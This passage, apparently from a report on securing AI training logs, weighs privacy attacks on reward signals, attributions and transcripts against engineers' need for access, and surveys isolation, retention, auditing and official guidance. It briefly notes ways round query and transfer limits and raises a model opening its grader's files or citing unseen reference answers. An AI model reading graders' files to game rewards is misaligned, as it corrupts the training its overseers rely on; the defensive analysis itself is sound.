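| Target-released | A training service returns log-probabilities | Coarser metrics, minimum batch sizes, query limits | Tests of altered explanations on images; partial evidence for query limits |
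| Attacker-derived | A customer changes words and compares the scores | Coarser scores, detection of suspicious queries | Partial evidence |
| Secondary disclosure | An engineer forwards a dashboard link | Logins, limited roles, encryption, short retention, access logs | Ordinary security practice |
| Privileged access | An engineer, auditor or AI agent opens training files | Limited roles, isolated reward code, supervised sessions | Ordinary security practice |
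| Released global artifact | A developer publishes a simplified reward model | Privacy audit before release | Canary audits of models, but not of reward explanations |

Oksuz and colleagues found that earlier reviews had proposed access controls and retention limits for explanations, but they list no tests of these measures against attacks. Tests matter more for partial restrictions, such as showing only averages, than for complete ones, because partial restrictions still let some information through.

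Attackers can evade query limits by spreading queries over many accounts, as they did in the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported. An efficient attack may also need so few queries that it looks like ordinary use.

### The case for wide access

Engineers have good reasons to want the raw logs. A reward model might give higher scores to text containing a phrase that has nothing to do with quality, and token attributions could show this long before the average reward looked odd. Reading transcripts can also reveal faults that no metric measures, such as a model referring to a reference solution it was never given. A faulty reward can affect everyone who uses the released model, so hiding the evidence could do more harm than a small privacy leak. Hiding even a simple metric makes training harder to manage, as Zhao and colleagues found when they had to choose learning rates without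 the training loss.

A developer can reduce the conflict by giving each role the least access it needs. Everyone working on a run could see averages, along with full details for the canaries, which contain no private data. A smaller group could open real transcripts for a stated reason and a limited time. This would slow some investigations, and a fault that affected only real prompts could go unnoticed for longer.

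The developer can also run the reward code in an isolated process that has no network access and returns only the rewards. The code needs attributions or activations to calculate token-level rewards, but the person who wrote it does not need a copy. Engineers can debug it on canaries. The rewards may still leak information, but gradients, activations and the original signs of the attributions stay inside the process. Isolation also stops a contractor's grader from sending reference answers elsewhere.

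Averaging signals before displaying them protects individual records but can hide faults. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and a bug gives two prompts out of 128 a reward of zero, the average falls by at most 0.016, too little to notice in a noisy chart. Separate averages for each topic would make the fault easier to find. Each topic group needs a minimum size, and the groups should not overlap, or a reader could subtract one average from another to isolate a few prompts.

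Keeping logs for a shorter time limits how much an intruder can copy in a single break-in. If a developer produces logs at a steady rate, keeping them for 30 days leaves about a twelfth as much material as keeping them for a year. However, users may discover a fault months after training, when the relevant logs would already be deleted. The developer could keep the settings, averages and canary results, along with a small sample of transcripts under stricter controls, and delete the rest. The deletion has to include copies in backups and outside dashboards.

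Encryption and access logs interfere less with engineers' work. Encryption protects data on a stolen disk or in an intercepted file, but not from an intruder with a stolen dashboard password, because the dashboard decrypts the data for anyone who logs in. An access log can trigger an alert when someone downloads an unusual amount of data and can help establish what an intruder took, which was still unclear after the Mercor breach. AI agents need separate accounts with limited permissions, and the model being trained should not be able to open its grader's files.

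Training services can limit what customers see with rules like Google's minimum batch size, but these rules make honest customers' problems harder to diagnose. One compromise is to apply them only to models whose weights are private.

Outside auditors may need access to every signal, but not necessarily for real users' data. An auditor could write the canaries, flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into training, and give the developer only the included ones. After training, the auditor would hand over the rest, and the developer would score all the canaries and return the signals. A dishonest developer could remove the canaries before training, so the auditor would have to observe the run or inspect its records. The audit could take place under supervision on the developer's computers, and the auditor would take away only the error rates and bounds.

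### What official guidance covers

Current guidance on AI security covers model weights more than training logs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, it requires companies to protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access and theft, and to address insider risks.

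The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025 and that enforcement starts a year later. The experts who led the drafting expected the security chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A smaller company that trained a reward model on its customers' conversations would probably fall outside that chapter.

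The code's security measures stop applying once a developer publishes the weights. That makes sense for the weights, which are no longer secret, but the log still contains private prompts and preference data. Publication can also make a stolen log more revealing, because SIPIT and similar attacks need the weights to recover a prompt from hidden activations.

An influential report by RAND, a US research institute, sets out five security levels for protecting AI models. Its stated subject is also model weights. Some protections for weights, such as encryption and limits on insiders' access, would work equally well for logs of training signals. Others depend on file size. At 16-bit precision, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes, while token-level rewards for a million 1,000-token responses take up 2 gigabytes. A system that blocks or slows very large transfers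 might therefore stop someone from stealing the weights but not the log.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but it comes closer to addressing the risks of training signals because it includes membership inference and model inversion among the attacks developers should consider when they assess threats. A developer who did this thoroughly would have to check who can read the training log. General security standards such as NIST's SP 800-53 already cover access rights, encryption and audit records for any information system, so developers can apply them to training logs without waiting for rules specific to AI.
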